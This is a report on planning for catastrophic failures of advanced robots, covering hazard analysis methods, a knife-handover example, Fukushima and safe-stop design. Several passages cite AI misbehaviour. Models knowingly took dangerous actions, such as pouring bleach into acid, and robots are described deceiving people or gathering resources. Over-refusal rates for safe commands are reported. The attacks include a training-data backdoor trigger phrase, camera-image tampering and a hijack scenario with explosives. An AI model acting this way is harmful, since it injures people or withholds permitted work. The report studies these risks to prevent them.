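# Planning for the worst failures of advanced robots before deployment

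## What advanced robots are and what counts as a catastrophic failure

In safety planning, an advanced robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses its own movements and works where people also live or work. Examples include walking and humanoid robots, driverless taxis (robotaxis) and drones. Unlike most earlier robots, they work outside fences, and companies are deploying so many that a fault too rare to appear in a trial may appear every week in a full fleet. So before release, someone has to work out what could go catastrophically wrong, how the machine will stop, who will respond and how much proof of safety is enough.

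A catastrophic failure is one that kills or seriously injures people, or disables many robots or services at once. By this definition, a failure can be catastrophic even if no robot touches anyone. For example, a few hundred robotaxis stalled at a city's junctions could keep an ambulance from reaching a patient.

### The machines and where they work

The newest of these machines differ from factory arms mainly in how they decide what to do. A factory arm repeats movements that an engineer programmed. A generalist robot runs a large neural network that has learned its behaviour from examples, and it takes instructions in ordinary language and attempts many different tasks. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that moving safely then involves more than avoiding collisions and excessive force. A household robot also has to know that it must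 not hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and that "clean the kitchen" does not permit mixing bleach with ammonia. Nobody can list all such rules in advance.

Humanoid robots are being used around the public before they have done much industrial work. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Over 60% went into entertainment, research or the collection of training data. About 19% went into service and guidance work, for instance in shops, 13% into manufacturing and only 5% into warehousing. Makers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, and 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, attributes most of the growth to parks, shops and other public places.

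Warehouses and homes are the next places companies want to use humanoid robots. The logistics company GXO plans to take up to 1,000 humanoids from Apptronik over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month, and Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it in American homes at the end of 2026. A person in a virtual-reality headset still controls NEO, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

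A rival, Figure, tested its learned model on whole household tasks, such as making a bed, in 30 homes that the robot had never seen. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robot finished 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The 44% failure rate suggests how often a robot still meets something in a home that it cannot handle, though an unfinished chore is not in itself an accident.

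Robotaxis are much further along. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was carrying the public in 14 American cities by September 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A fault that occurred once in a million rides would therefore happen there more than once a month on average. The fleet has about 4,000 cars, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months. Drones spray crops and deliver packages.

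### Fenced robots and the early deaths

On 25 January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a problem. The arm of a one-ton parts-retrieval robot struck him from behind and killed him. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the robot kept working and that half an hour passed before anyone found his body. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay the family $10 million. The family had argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

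The remedy was a fence that cut the robot's power when opened, but people still died after getting round it. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over such a fence instead of unhooking it, then accidentally started the arm. Posch (2026) adds in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that his colleagues did not know they could stop the machine by opening the fence.

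Three years later, an American die-casting operator who had finished a robotics course three weeks earlier went past a safety rail, apparently to clear scrap metal. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The gate in the rail had an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens, but he had not used the gate, and there was no other sensor to detect him. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from the US government's workplace-safety research institute, recommended backing up such gates with floor sensors, light beams or motion detectors that would halt the machine if anyone got past the barrier another way. It also recommended that a second worker stand by to switch the robot off whenever someone had to go inside. An editorial note from the CDC, the institute's parent agency, called the operator's death the first documented robot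 death in the United States. The CDC had overlooked the Ford case, which happened five years earlier, and this was an early sign of how poorly industries share information about their accidents.

Fences seem to have worked fairly well. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces from 1992 to 2017, and the count for each five-year period hardly changed while yearly installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This comparison is only suggestive, because it sets American deaths against worldwide installations and because a keyword search of accident records will have missed some cases. The circumstances of the deaths are stronger evidence, since 34 of the 41 involved stationary robots and at least 24 people died during maintenance, which brings workers within a robot's reach. For stationary robots, Layne still recommends guarded cells and a complete, locked power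 shutdown before anyone enters.

A humanoid robot in a shop has people within reach all day, so distance doesn't protect them. Cutting the power is also a much less useful safeguard, because a walking robot falls over without power. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was updated in 2025, but *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

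### The vocabulary of failure

A *hazard* is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a humanoid carrying a crate downstairs while someone climbs towards it. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The risk on those stairs is lower if the robot drops one crate in a million instead of one in a thousand, and lower still if the crate holds towels instead of engine parts.

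A *safe state* is a condition that a robot can reach and hold, and in which it endangers nobody. For a humanoid, this might be sitting on the floor with its motors off. Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if a fault leads to such a state, usually a stop. For example, a warehouse cart might brake when its sensors fail. A *fail-operational* design keeps essential functions working after a fault because stopping at once would be dangerous. A delivery drone that loses one motor has to stay in the air on the others until it can land. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, draws the same contrast between a malfunctioning ground robot in a crowded square, which can stop and wait, and a drone, which needs somewhere to land or, at worst, somewhere to crash without killing anyone.

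*Defence in depth* means putting several protective layers between a fault and a person, for example a speed limit in a humanoid's software, a separate sensor that detects contact, and motors too weak to break a bone. A *common-cause failure* weakens this protection because one cause disables several layers or several robots together. If the speed limiter and the contact sensor share a power supply, for example, one blown fuse disables both. Suppose each of two layers fails once in every 1,000 times the robot needs it. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in a million times. If one failure in ten has a cause that the layers share, both fail about once in 10,000 times, which is a hundred times as often.

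### Three scales of catastrophe

The smallest catastrophe is a *single-robot accident*, in which one machine kills or gravely injures someone. The maker plans for it in the robot's design, and the site operator (the company that runs the warehouse or shop) plans for it with floor rules, training and first aid. Regulators set minimum standards for both, and an ordinary ambulance crew can respond. This arrangement works badly in homes because a household has no safety manager and visitors get no training, so the maker has to do more of the planning.

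In a *fleet failure*, one fault stops or misdirects all the robots that share a maker's software or network. The cause could be a bad update, a lost data connection, or a city-wide event that every robot handles in the same wrong way. In December 2025, for example, a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo cars stuck at dark traffic lights. Each stopped robot may be in a safe state, but harm comes from all of them stopping together, often where other people need to pass. Only the company running the fleet can diagnose the fault and clear the machines, but police and fire crews will meet them first, so they need to agree on a plan with the company beforehand. A regulator has to decide when to suspend the service and when to let it resume.

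The largest scale is a *failure across makers*, in which robots from many companies fail or come under hostile control at the same time. This can happen because different brands can share a supplier's chip, a cloud service or the same underlying AI model. Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attacker who uses a flaw common to many robots to send them with explosives to attack the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the roads to emergency services. About a million people live or work in the area. The scenario is speculative, and it assumes an AI capable of coordinating the whole attack. A milder version, in which many makers' robots stop working at once, would not require an attacker.

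Planning for that falls to national governments, since no maker can see or halt another maker's machines. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and Counterpoint Research puts the share of the five largest makers at 86%. In an emergency, a government outside China would have only a few companies to reach, but they would be abroad and it would probably have no legal power over them.

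### Accidents and attacks

In engineering, safety concerns accidents, such as when a part breaks, software encounters a situation nobody foresaw, or a person steps into the wrong place. It also has to cover cases where nothing breaks but the robot does something its owner never wanted, such as switching off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. Security concerns attacks, in which somebody tries to cause the failure. A million hours without an accident are some guide to the next million if conditions stay the same, but they are weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker changes the conditions on purpose and looks for the worst moment. Sinha and colleagues describe an intruder who edits a warning sign out of a robot's camera images, so the robot walks into a danger zone even though all its motors and sensors work.

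A robot plan needs to cover both physical safety and cybersecurity because a measure that serves one can undermine the other. Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots carry a wireless receiver for safe shutdown. The receiver would help stop a robot wandering into traffic, but it would also let anyone who steals the access keys halt thousands of robots at once. If access is too restricted, a firefighter cannot switch off a robot blocking a stairwell. Safety and security teams therefore have to settle the design together, but most of the studies that Sárosi reviewed concern physical safety, and fewer deal with cybersecurity.

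### An example robot and the order of the work

Rare failures are easier to think about with a specific machine in mind, so this report uses an invented humanoid called the example robot. It weighs 70 kg, stands 1.7 m tall and walks using a learned controller. Its maker sells it first to warehouses and later to homes, and the fleet grows from 50 robots to 50,000. Each robot works 3,000 hours a year, or a little over eight hours a day. A fleet of 50,000 is large but plausible, since Counterpoint Research expects the whole industry to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026.

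The first 50 robots together work 150,000 hours a year, and the full fleet works 150 million. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on average once in a million hours. In the small fleet, it would occur about once in seven years, and there would be roughly an 86% chance that it didn't occur in the first year. In the full fleet, it would occur 150 times a year, nearly three times a week. By then, many of the robots would be working in homes, near stairs and small children.

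Much of the planning therefore has to happen before there is experience to learn from. The maker first lists what could go wrong, then designs a safe way for the robot to stop and protects it against hijacking. Red teams, which can be people or programs, then try to make the robot fail before real users or attackers do. Next, the maker and the regulator decide how much evidence is enough and release the robot in stages, each with limits on where it works, what it does or how many are in use. The operator's emergency plan has to be ready before the first stage, and government plans for many robots failing at once have to be ready before fleets grow large. Both kinds of plan can be judged against past disasters in older industries, where some emergency plans worked and others existed only on paper.

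## Listing what could go wrong

A maker can only design against a danger that someone has thought of, so planning starts with hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a machine could cause harm. Engineers mostly use three methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from the parts and work out how each could break. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to its causes. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for commands that would be dangerous even if nothing broke.

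The same task can illustrate all three. Suppose the example robot, now working in a home, hands a kitchen knife to its owner. It holds out the handle, a force sensor in its wrist detects the owner pulling, and a camera shows a hand around the handle. Then the robot opens its gripper.

### Starting from the parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each part of a machine could fail, why, and what would happen next. For example, if a robot releases a knife when its wrist sensor detects a pull, the sensor could stick at zero, and the robot would not let go. The sensor could also register a pull when there is none, and the robot might drop the knife. A common extension of FMEA also rates each failure for severity and probability, so that engineers deal with the worst first.

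*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) traces the method to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems. The method is good at finding unreliable parts, but analysts examine one failure at a time, so they miss accidents that require more than one. They also spend as long on harmless failures as on dangerous ones, and they miss accidents in which every part does what its designer specified.

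### Starting from the accident

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. The worry was that some combination of faults could cause an accidental launch. The analyst writes one unwanted event at the top of a page, asks what could directly cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. The analyst joins causes with "or" if any one of them is enough, and with "and" if they must all occur together.

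For the knife, the top event in the fault tree might be that the robot lets go while nobody is holding the handle. This happens if the gripper breaks or if the controller mistakenly orders a release. The mistaken order requires the wrist sensor to falsely detect a pull and the camera to falsely detect a hand. The broken gripper deserves attention first because it can cause the accident alone, while the mistaken order requires two failures.

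Fault trees also let engineers estimate how often a failure will happen. Suppose the sensor reports a false pull once in 1,000 handovers, and the camera wrongly confirms a hand once in 100. If the two errors are independent, they happen together once in 100,000 handovers. With 50,000 robots each handing over one knife a day, that is one dropped knife every two days. But suppose half the false pulls come from a loose sleeve that snags the handle, and the camera always mistakes the sleeve for a hand. The robots then drop a knife about once in 2,000 handovers, or 25 times a day. Engineers have to think of shared causes like the sleeve themselves, because the arithmetic can't reveal them.

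Thomas's main criticism is that a fault tree records what the analyst already knows and gives little help in finding anything else. One tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system left out the possibility that a controller would not notice an alert on the screen. Fault trees are particularly weak on software, because analysts often put it in a single box marked "software failure" without analyzing it further. For a robot that runs a large learned model, that box would cover much of the risk.

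### Starting from the commands

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA to find accidents in which no part breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as one example. Engineers expected its leg sensors to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. When the signals came, the software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

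An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses that nobody would accept, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. Check each command for ways in which it could create a hazard.
4. Work out why each dangerous command might occur, and why a correct command might not take effect.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that the older methods found, and many more, in less time and for less money. They helped develop the method, so that claim needs independent support. STPA also produces long lists of scenarios without probabilities to rank them. For a new robot, it makes sense to use STPA for the software and the people, and FMEA and fault trees for motors, brakes and sensors with known failure rates.

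### A worked example: handing over a knife

The losses here are death or serious injury to a person, and damage to the home. Four hazards could lead to them:

- The blade touches someone.
- Nobody has a firm hold on the knife.
- The robot loses its balance within reach of a person.
- The knife reaches someone who cannot handle it safely, such as a child.

Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards and describing them without the word "unsafe," because it doesn't specify what the designer has to prevent.

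In the control structure, the owner gives a spoken instruction to the planner, the learned model that chooses what to do. The planner commands a motion controller, which moves the arm and gripper. The wrist sensor and camera send information back up the structure. The maker is at the top because it trains the model, sends updates and receives accident reports. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, and many accidents begin when that picture is wrong.

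A command can be dangerous in four ways, and the table applies them to two of the robot's commands.

| Command | Robot does not give it | Robot gives it in the wrong situation | Wrong time or order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the arm | The owner reaches past the blade to get the knife | The robot offers the knife to a toddler | The arm extends before the handle faces the owner | The arm keeps pushing and knocks the owner over |
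| Open the gripper | The owner tugs, and the 70 kg robot topples | The robot lets go when only a sleeve is touching the handle | The robot lets go before the owner's fingers close | The gripper opens partway, and the blade twists as the owner pulls |

The analyst then looks for causes. In the sleeve case, the sensor and camera may both work as specified, but the controller wrongly registers that the owner has the knife. In the toddler case, the owner may have said "give her the knife" and the planner selected the wrong person. A correct command can also fail in execution, as when the controller signals the gripper to hold on but the knife is greasy and slips. The analysis should also cover the owner's mistakes. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024), a study of a robot that hands over medicine, applies STPA to user errors.

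The analyst turns each dangerous command into a requirement by reversing it. The robot must keep its grip on the knife until it detects both a steady pull and fingers around the handle. It must also let go quickly when someone pulls hard, before the robot topples. These two requirements conflict, because a snagged sleeve can also pull hard. The maker could run tests to find the best compromise, or it could have the robot lay the knife on a counter and step back. That removes the handover and all the hazards of letting go, but it adds a requirement that no child can reach the counter.

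### Why the list stays incomplete

Two commands and four kinds of error give eight boxes, but there is no limit to the situations that could go in each one. Suppose a kitchen contains 200 objects, and the robot can do 20 things with any two of them in front of 10 kinds of people. That makes about four million combinations, and one analyst spending a minute on each would need more than 30 working years to check them. This count also excludes many dangers, such as those that involve three objects or something that happened an hour earlier.

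Instead of trying to list every rule, Sinha and colleagues propose three broad categories of risk.

*Contextual hazards* depend on the situation around the robot. Some are physical, such as a fall or too much force, and engineers can describe them with measurements. Others depend on what objects are for and who is present, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaving a blanket on a space heater, which could start a fire long after the robot has left the room.

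*Misalignment* means that the robot does something people would not want, although the user meant no harm. The robot can make a bad plan, such as cutting a building's power at the wrong time, or carry out a movement badly, such as crushing a bag of crisps while fetching it. Its actions can also fail to match its reasoning. Sinha and colleagues include robots that deceive people or gather resources to help them finish a task, though they present this as a longer-term risk.

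*Adversarial actors* are people who misuse or attack a robot. For example, an attacker could plant a phrase such as "for testing only" in the training data so that the robot drops its safety behaviour whenever it hears the phrase.

The categories overlap. A robot that mixes bleach with ammonia when its owner asks for a clean kitchen has missed a contextual hazard and misread what the owner wanted. The categories are therefore more useful for helping an analyst think of hazards than for classifying them.

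Even a hazard that the robot recognises can cause an accident. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six AI models on harmless instructions in scenes that contained a hidden danger. In one, the robot had to clear a knife off a cutting board, but the only free surface was a child's toy box. The models chose the dangerous action 14% of the time when asked in a chat what a robot should do, and 47% of the time when they controlled a simulated arm. Across all the settings, the models had pointed out the hazard beforehand in 73% of the unsafe cases. One model wrote that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway, and mentioned the gas in its report.

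The increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while three closed models showed no measurable increase. The test covered only eleven tasks and one simulated arm, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the result gives makers a good reason not to rely on a written quiz to check whether a robot will avoid the hazards on their list.

### Lists written by language models

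Language models can consider far more situations than a team of engineers has time for. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that lists the hazards of each command before the robot acts. A language model examines the command alone, then with a description of the room, and then with what the system knows about the person. Each time, it looks for physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that appear only afterwards, making 12 checks in total.

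SafeGate then matches each hazard to one of the researchers' hand-written templates, which set out conditions for preventing the harm. It uses fixed rules to decide whether to authorise the command, refuse it or ask a person for more information. Each authorised command comes with a "task safety contract", a list of conditions that the system checks while the robot works.

On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o, the language model SafeGate used for its hazard analysis, also authorised no unsafe commands when tested on its own, but it authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones. Two earlier systems that check commands against rules authorised 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. The grid and templates therefore seem to reduce needless refusals without letting more unsafe commands through.

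SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, asking for more information on only 28.3% of them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. It made no errors in 100 trials with unsafe commands, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. If each of the 50,000 example robots received one unsafe command a year, a 3% rate would mean 1,500 dangerous authorisations a year. In a further 30 simulated scenarios SafeGate blocked every command, but all 30 were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. When SafeGate finds a hazard that has no template, it asks the user to create one, which is a lot to expect of a householder.

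Other researchers have used language models to draft whole STPA analyses. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, wrote software that creates a box for every command and every kind of error. The model must fill each box or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a category. Even so, when five models analysed the same three machines, their averages ranged from 45 to 183 dangerous commands per machine. A longer list is not necessarily better, but with a gap this large, a maker who uses one model could easily miss something that another would find. Tetteh and colleagues have several models analyse the same system and pass the disagreements to engineers to examine.

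Models can also flag a scene because it contains a dangerous-looking object, whether or not the situation is dangerous. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a test in which AI models judged pairs of scenes with the same knife cut, where only the position of a person's hand made one scene dangerous. Eight models flagged every dangerous scene, but seven of them also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones. A hazard list that includes "knife" for every kitchen scene would not help a robot decide when to hand one over.

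Language models are useful for suggesting hazards, but engineers still have to decide which ones are real and what to do about them. Automated searches for failures, which red teams also use, can find hazards that nobody wrote down.

### Choosing the worst case

The list could go on forever, so planners have to decide how severe an event to prepare for. The *worst credible event* is the worst one they think could really happen. The *design basis* is the set of worst events a system is built to withstand. Anything more severe is *beyond the design basis*, and planners rely on emergency measures to handle it, if the plan includes any.

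For the example robot, the design basis might include the failure of any one motor and a two-hour loss of the internet connection. It might exclude a bad update that makes thousands of robots fall at the same moment. Setting a limit is reasonable because no maker can build for everything. The limit becomes a problem when planners treat events beyond it as impossible, or when an event slightly worse than planned causes complete failure.

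### Fukushima

The Japanese utility TEPCO originally designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves that reached the region after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. By 2009 it had raised the figure to 6.1 metres. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake produced a tsunami that reached about 14 to 15 metres at the plant. The ground around the four worst-hit reactors was only 10 metres above sea level.

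TEPCO had received warnings. Geologists had found sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried far inland. In 2002 a Japanese government earthquake body said that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast, including opposite Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO used that assumption to calculate a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. Managers thought the assumption too uncertain to act on and asked an engineering society to study the method. TEPCO reported the figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

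The earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and its diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded generators, switchboards and batteries, many of them in basements. Only one of the plant's 13 generators kept supplying power, an air-cooled unit on higher ground that helped save two reactors. Three other reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

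The generators were supposed to protect the plant from a loss of outside power, but one earthquake led to the loss of both, a common-cause failure. Thomas uses the case to criticise event trees, diagrams that start from an initial failure and follow whether each safety barrier works. The criticism is that analysts often assume the barriers fail independently. Japanese safety guidance had also allowed designers to ignore a long loss of all mains and generator power, on the assumption that one or the other would soon be restored.

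A robot company could repeat this mistake if its robots and its recovery crews depended on the same mobile network. An outage would stop the robots and prevent the company from sending anyone to move them.

### Likelihood or consequence

Planners disagree about how much a low probability should count. One approach multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do. An accident that kills one person and has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year then counts the same as one that kills 1,000 people and has a one-in-10,000 chance, because both average 0.1 deaths a year. This lets a maker compare very different hazards and spend money where it saves the most lives. Without considering probability at all, planners could spend their whole budget on far-fetched disasters and neglect the falls that injure people every week.

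The opposing view is that planners should start from the consequences, because estimates for rare events are often badly wrong. If the true chance of the 1,000-death accident is one in 100 in any year, it averages ten deaths a year. Leveson and Thomas cite a lithium-ion aircraft battery that its manufacturer expected to vent once in ten million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They also describe a chemical company that in the 1970s judged a catalyst to be inert. The catalyst's composition later changed, and it contributed to two explosions. The company's engineers still treated it as inert when they designed another plant, which also had a serious accident.

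Software failures are harder to assign probabilities to than mechanical ones. Engineers can measure how fast a motor wears out, but a flaw in a program is there from the start and causes trouble whenever the right situation arises. Thomas argues that if engineers know of such a flaw, they should fix it, and if they don't know of it, they have no data from which to estimate its probability. The probability of an attacker's choices is no easier to estimate.

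TEPCO's managers did not need to settle on an exact tsunami height to put some generators uphill or make the generator rooms watertight. The Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the earthquake, stood nearly 15 metres above the sea and shut down safely after a tsunami of about 13 metres. Still, the case for planning around consequences looks stronger in hindsight than it was at the time, because TEPCO's managers had several estimates of the tsunami risk and many alarming estimates never come true.

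It is probably best to use probabilities where good data exist, as for motors and brakes, and when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Planners should not remove a mass-casualty event from the emergency plan just because its estimated probability is low, especially if the estimate depends on new software or on the assumption that several safeguards would fail independently.

### Practical remedies

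Planners can begin with the outcomes they would never accept and work backwards. For the example robot, these might be a child's death, a robot blocking a fire escape, and thousands of robots stopping at once in one city. This keeps the list short enough for managers to read and lets planners consider how to limit the harm without first predicting every cause.

Planners should also write down what the plan assumes, because assumptions can stop being true without anyone noticing. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The designers of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system had assumed that pilots would obey it even if an air traffic controller contradicted it. Leveson and Thomas explain that one airline had gone a long time without training its pilots to do this, and that the control centre had been running at night with one controller when there should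 have been two. Checking either assumption could have given a warning before the collision.

Leveson and Thomas recommend recording, for each assumption, how and when someone will check it and what they will do if it fails. They advise deciding on the action in advance, since people under pressure tend to explain away bad news. The maker of the example robot might write the following.

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Action |
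|---|---|---|
| Only adults take knives from the robot | A camera detects a child within reach during a handover | The robot stops handing over knives until engineers have reviewed the case |
| Updates reach only a few robots at a time | More than 1% of the fleet installs the same update within an hour | The maker halts the update |
| Staff can contact crews when robots lose their connection | One network outage cuts off both | The maker gives crews radios that do not use that network |

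Finally, the plan needs a response that works whatever the cause. If robots stop in a hospital corridor, staff have to clear a path before anyone knows whether the cause was a bad update, a network failure or an attack. They need a way to make each robot safe to touch, equipment that can move a 70 kg robot, and a phone number that someone answers at night. The maker should test all three with its network switched off, since an emergency plan may not work if it depends on the system that failed.

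## Designing a safe way to stop

Most plans for a robot failure begin with stopping the robot. On a factory arm, that usually means cutting the power. But cutting the power makes a humanoid fall over and a drone crash. The maker has to choose a safe state for each machine, make sure the machine can reach it even with some parts broken, and decide what is allowed to order the stop.

### Three ways to stop a machine

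IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. NFPA 79, its American counterpart, uses the same three, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to NFPA 79?* summarises:

- *Category 0* cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- *Category 1* uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts their power.
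- *Category 2* brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* defines an emergency stop as a safety function that a person starts with a single action, usually by pressing a button. It may use Category 0 or Category 1, but not Category 2, because Category 2 leaves the motors powered and the machine could move again while someone is reaching into it. American rules allowed only Category 0 for emergency stops until 2002, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*.

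The better stop category depends on the danger. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a mill that rolls cold metal sheet under high tension. A Category 1 stop releases the tension gradually, while suddenly cutting the power leaves the sheet taut and liable to break. But if the mill catches fire, the power should go off immediately.

Cutting the power is a good way to stop most electric robot arms, because spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints when the current stops. Hydraulic arms are riskier. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, warns in its technical manual that a leaking hydraulic line can let an arm drop on a worker.

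### Why cutting the power fails for a walking robot

The 70 kg example robot has its centre of mass about 0.9 m above the floor. The energy released in a fall is mass times gravity times height, which here is 70 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 620 joules. A 10 kg toolbox would have to fall more than six metres to release as much.

A toppling robot's head hits the ground at about 7 m/s (25 km/h) if the robot is modelled as a rigid, uniform rod 1.7 m long that starts from rest and pivots about its feet. The energy lost in falling becomes rotational energy, so the top of the rod lands at √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) m/s, where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the rod's length. An object dropped from the same height lands at 5.8 m/s. The head lands faster because the parts of the body near the feet land slowly, and the rigid body transfers some of their energy to the head.

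In a real fall, a robot with limp joints folds at the knees and hips, which slows the head. Its centre of mass comes to rest perhaps 10 cm above the floor, which reduces the energy released by about 70 joules, while walking at 1 m/s adds 35. A person underneath would absorb only part of the energy. The figures therefore indicate the scale of the hazard but do not predict injury. Even so, a blow from just part of a 70 kg robot could kill a small child.

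The brakes that make an arm safe could make this fall worse. If they locked every joint when the power failed, the humanoid would topple like the rigid body in the calculation. Joints that resist movement without locking would let it sink more slowly.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that a Category 0 stop on a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it, because the robot can no longer catch itself or lower itself under control. Its author, the technology chief of the robot safety supplier FORT Robotics, has a commercial interest in more elaborate ways of stopping, but the arithmetic supports the argument.

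### Kneeling, sitting and keeping people away

A humanoid that stops while standing is not in a safe state, because it needs its motors to stay upright. Since the motors stay powered, this is a Category 2 stop. For an emergency stop, the robot has to get down first and then cut the power, which is a Category 1 stop. The table shows how much energy a fall from each position could release, using assumed heights for the lower two.

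| Position | Height of centre of mass | Energy left to fall | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.9 m | 620 J | Continuous power and balance |
| Kneeling | 0.5 m | 340 J | Working legs and a little floor in front |
| Sitting on the floor | 0.25 m | 170 J | Working legs, more time and clear floor behind |

Kneeling is probably the better choice in a narrow warehouse aisle. Sitting is better where people will gather round the robot afterwards, since a kneeling robot can still tip over. Both may fail on a staircase, where the robot might have to hold the rail or keep going to the next landing.

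From a standing lean of five degrees, the rigid body in the calculation takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor, which leaves some time to act. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, require a robot to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). That would allow about 60 corrections during the fall. But corrections are useless if the fault has disabled a leg motor, the battery or the sensor that tracks the robot's tilt. A controlled descent therefore needs reserve power and a way to cope with a failed joint. Sárosi found that researchers are working on this under the name fault-tolerant control, which covers both hardware failures and falls.

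A controlled descent also needs a deadline. If the controller has gone wrong, the robot may keep walking after someone presses the stop button. The maker could add a separate timer that cuts the power, say, three seconds after the button is pressed, whether or not the robot is down. The robot might then fall, but that is usually better than letting a 70 kg machine keep moving.

The other approach is to keep people out of reach. A falling robot can hit anyone within a radius of at least 1.7 m, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers another 1.7 m during the fall. Keeping anyone from walking under it would therefore take about 3.4 m of clear floor on every side. Some areas of a warehouse have that much space, but few living rooms are nearly seven metres across.

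Machine Design proposes zones that grow and shrink with the robot's speed, the friction of the floor and the height of its centre of mass, so that the robot slows down before anyone is in danger. The Chinese standards advise a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. Slowing down gives the robot and the person more time to react and makes a walking collision gentler. It barely reduces the energy of a fall, because the example robot has only about 9 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, compared with about 620 joules of potential energy when standing.

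### The unfinished standard

ISO has no finished standard for robots that have to balance. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a proposal page from BSI, Britain's national standards body, explains the gap in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and the one for personal-care robots does not apply in industry.

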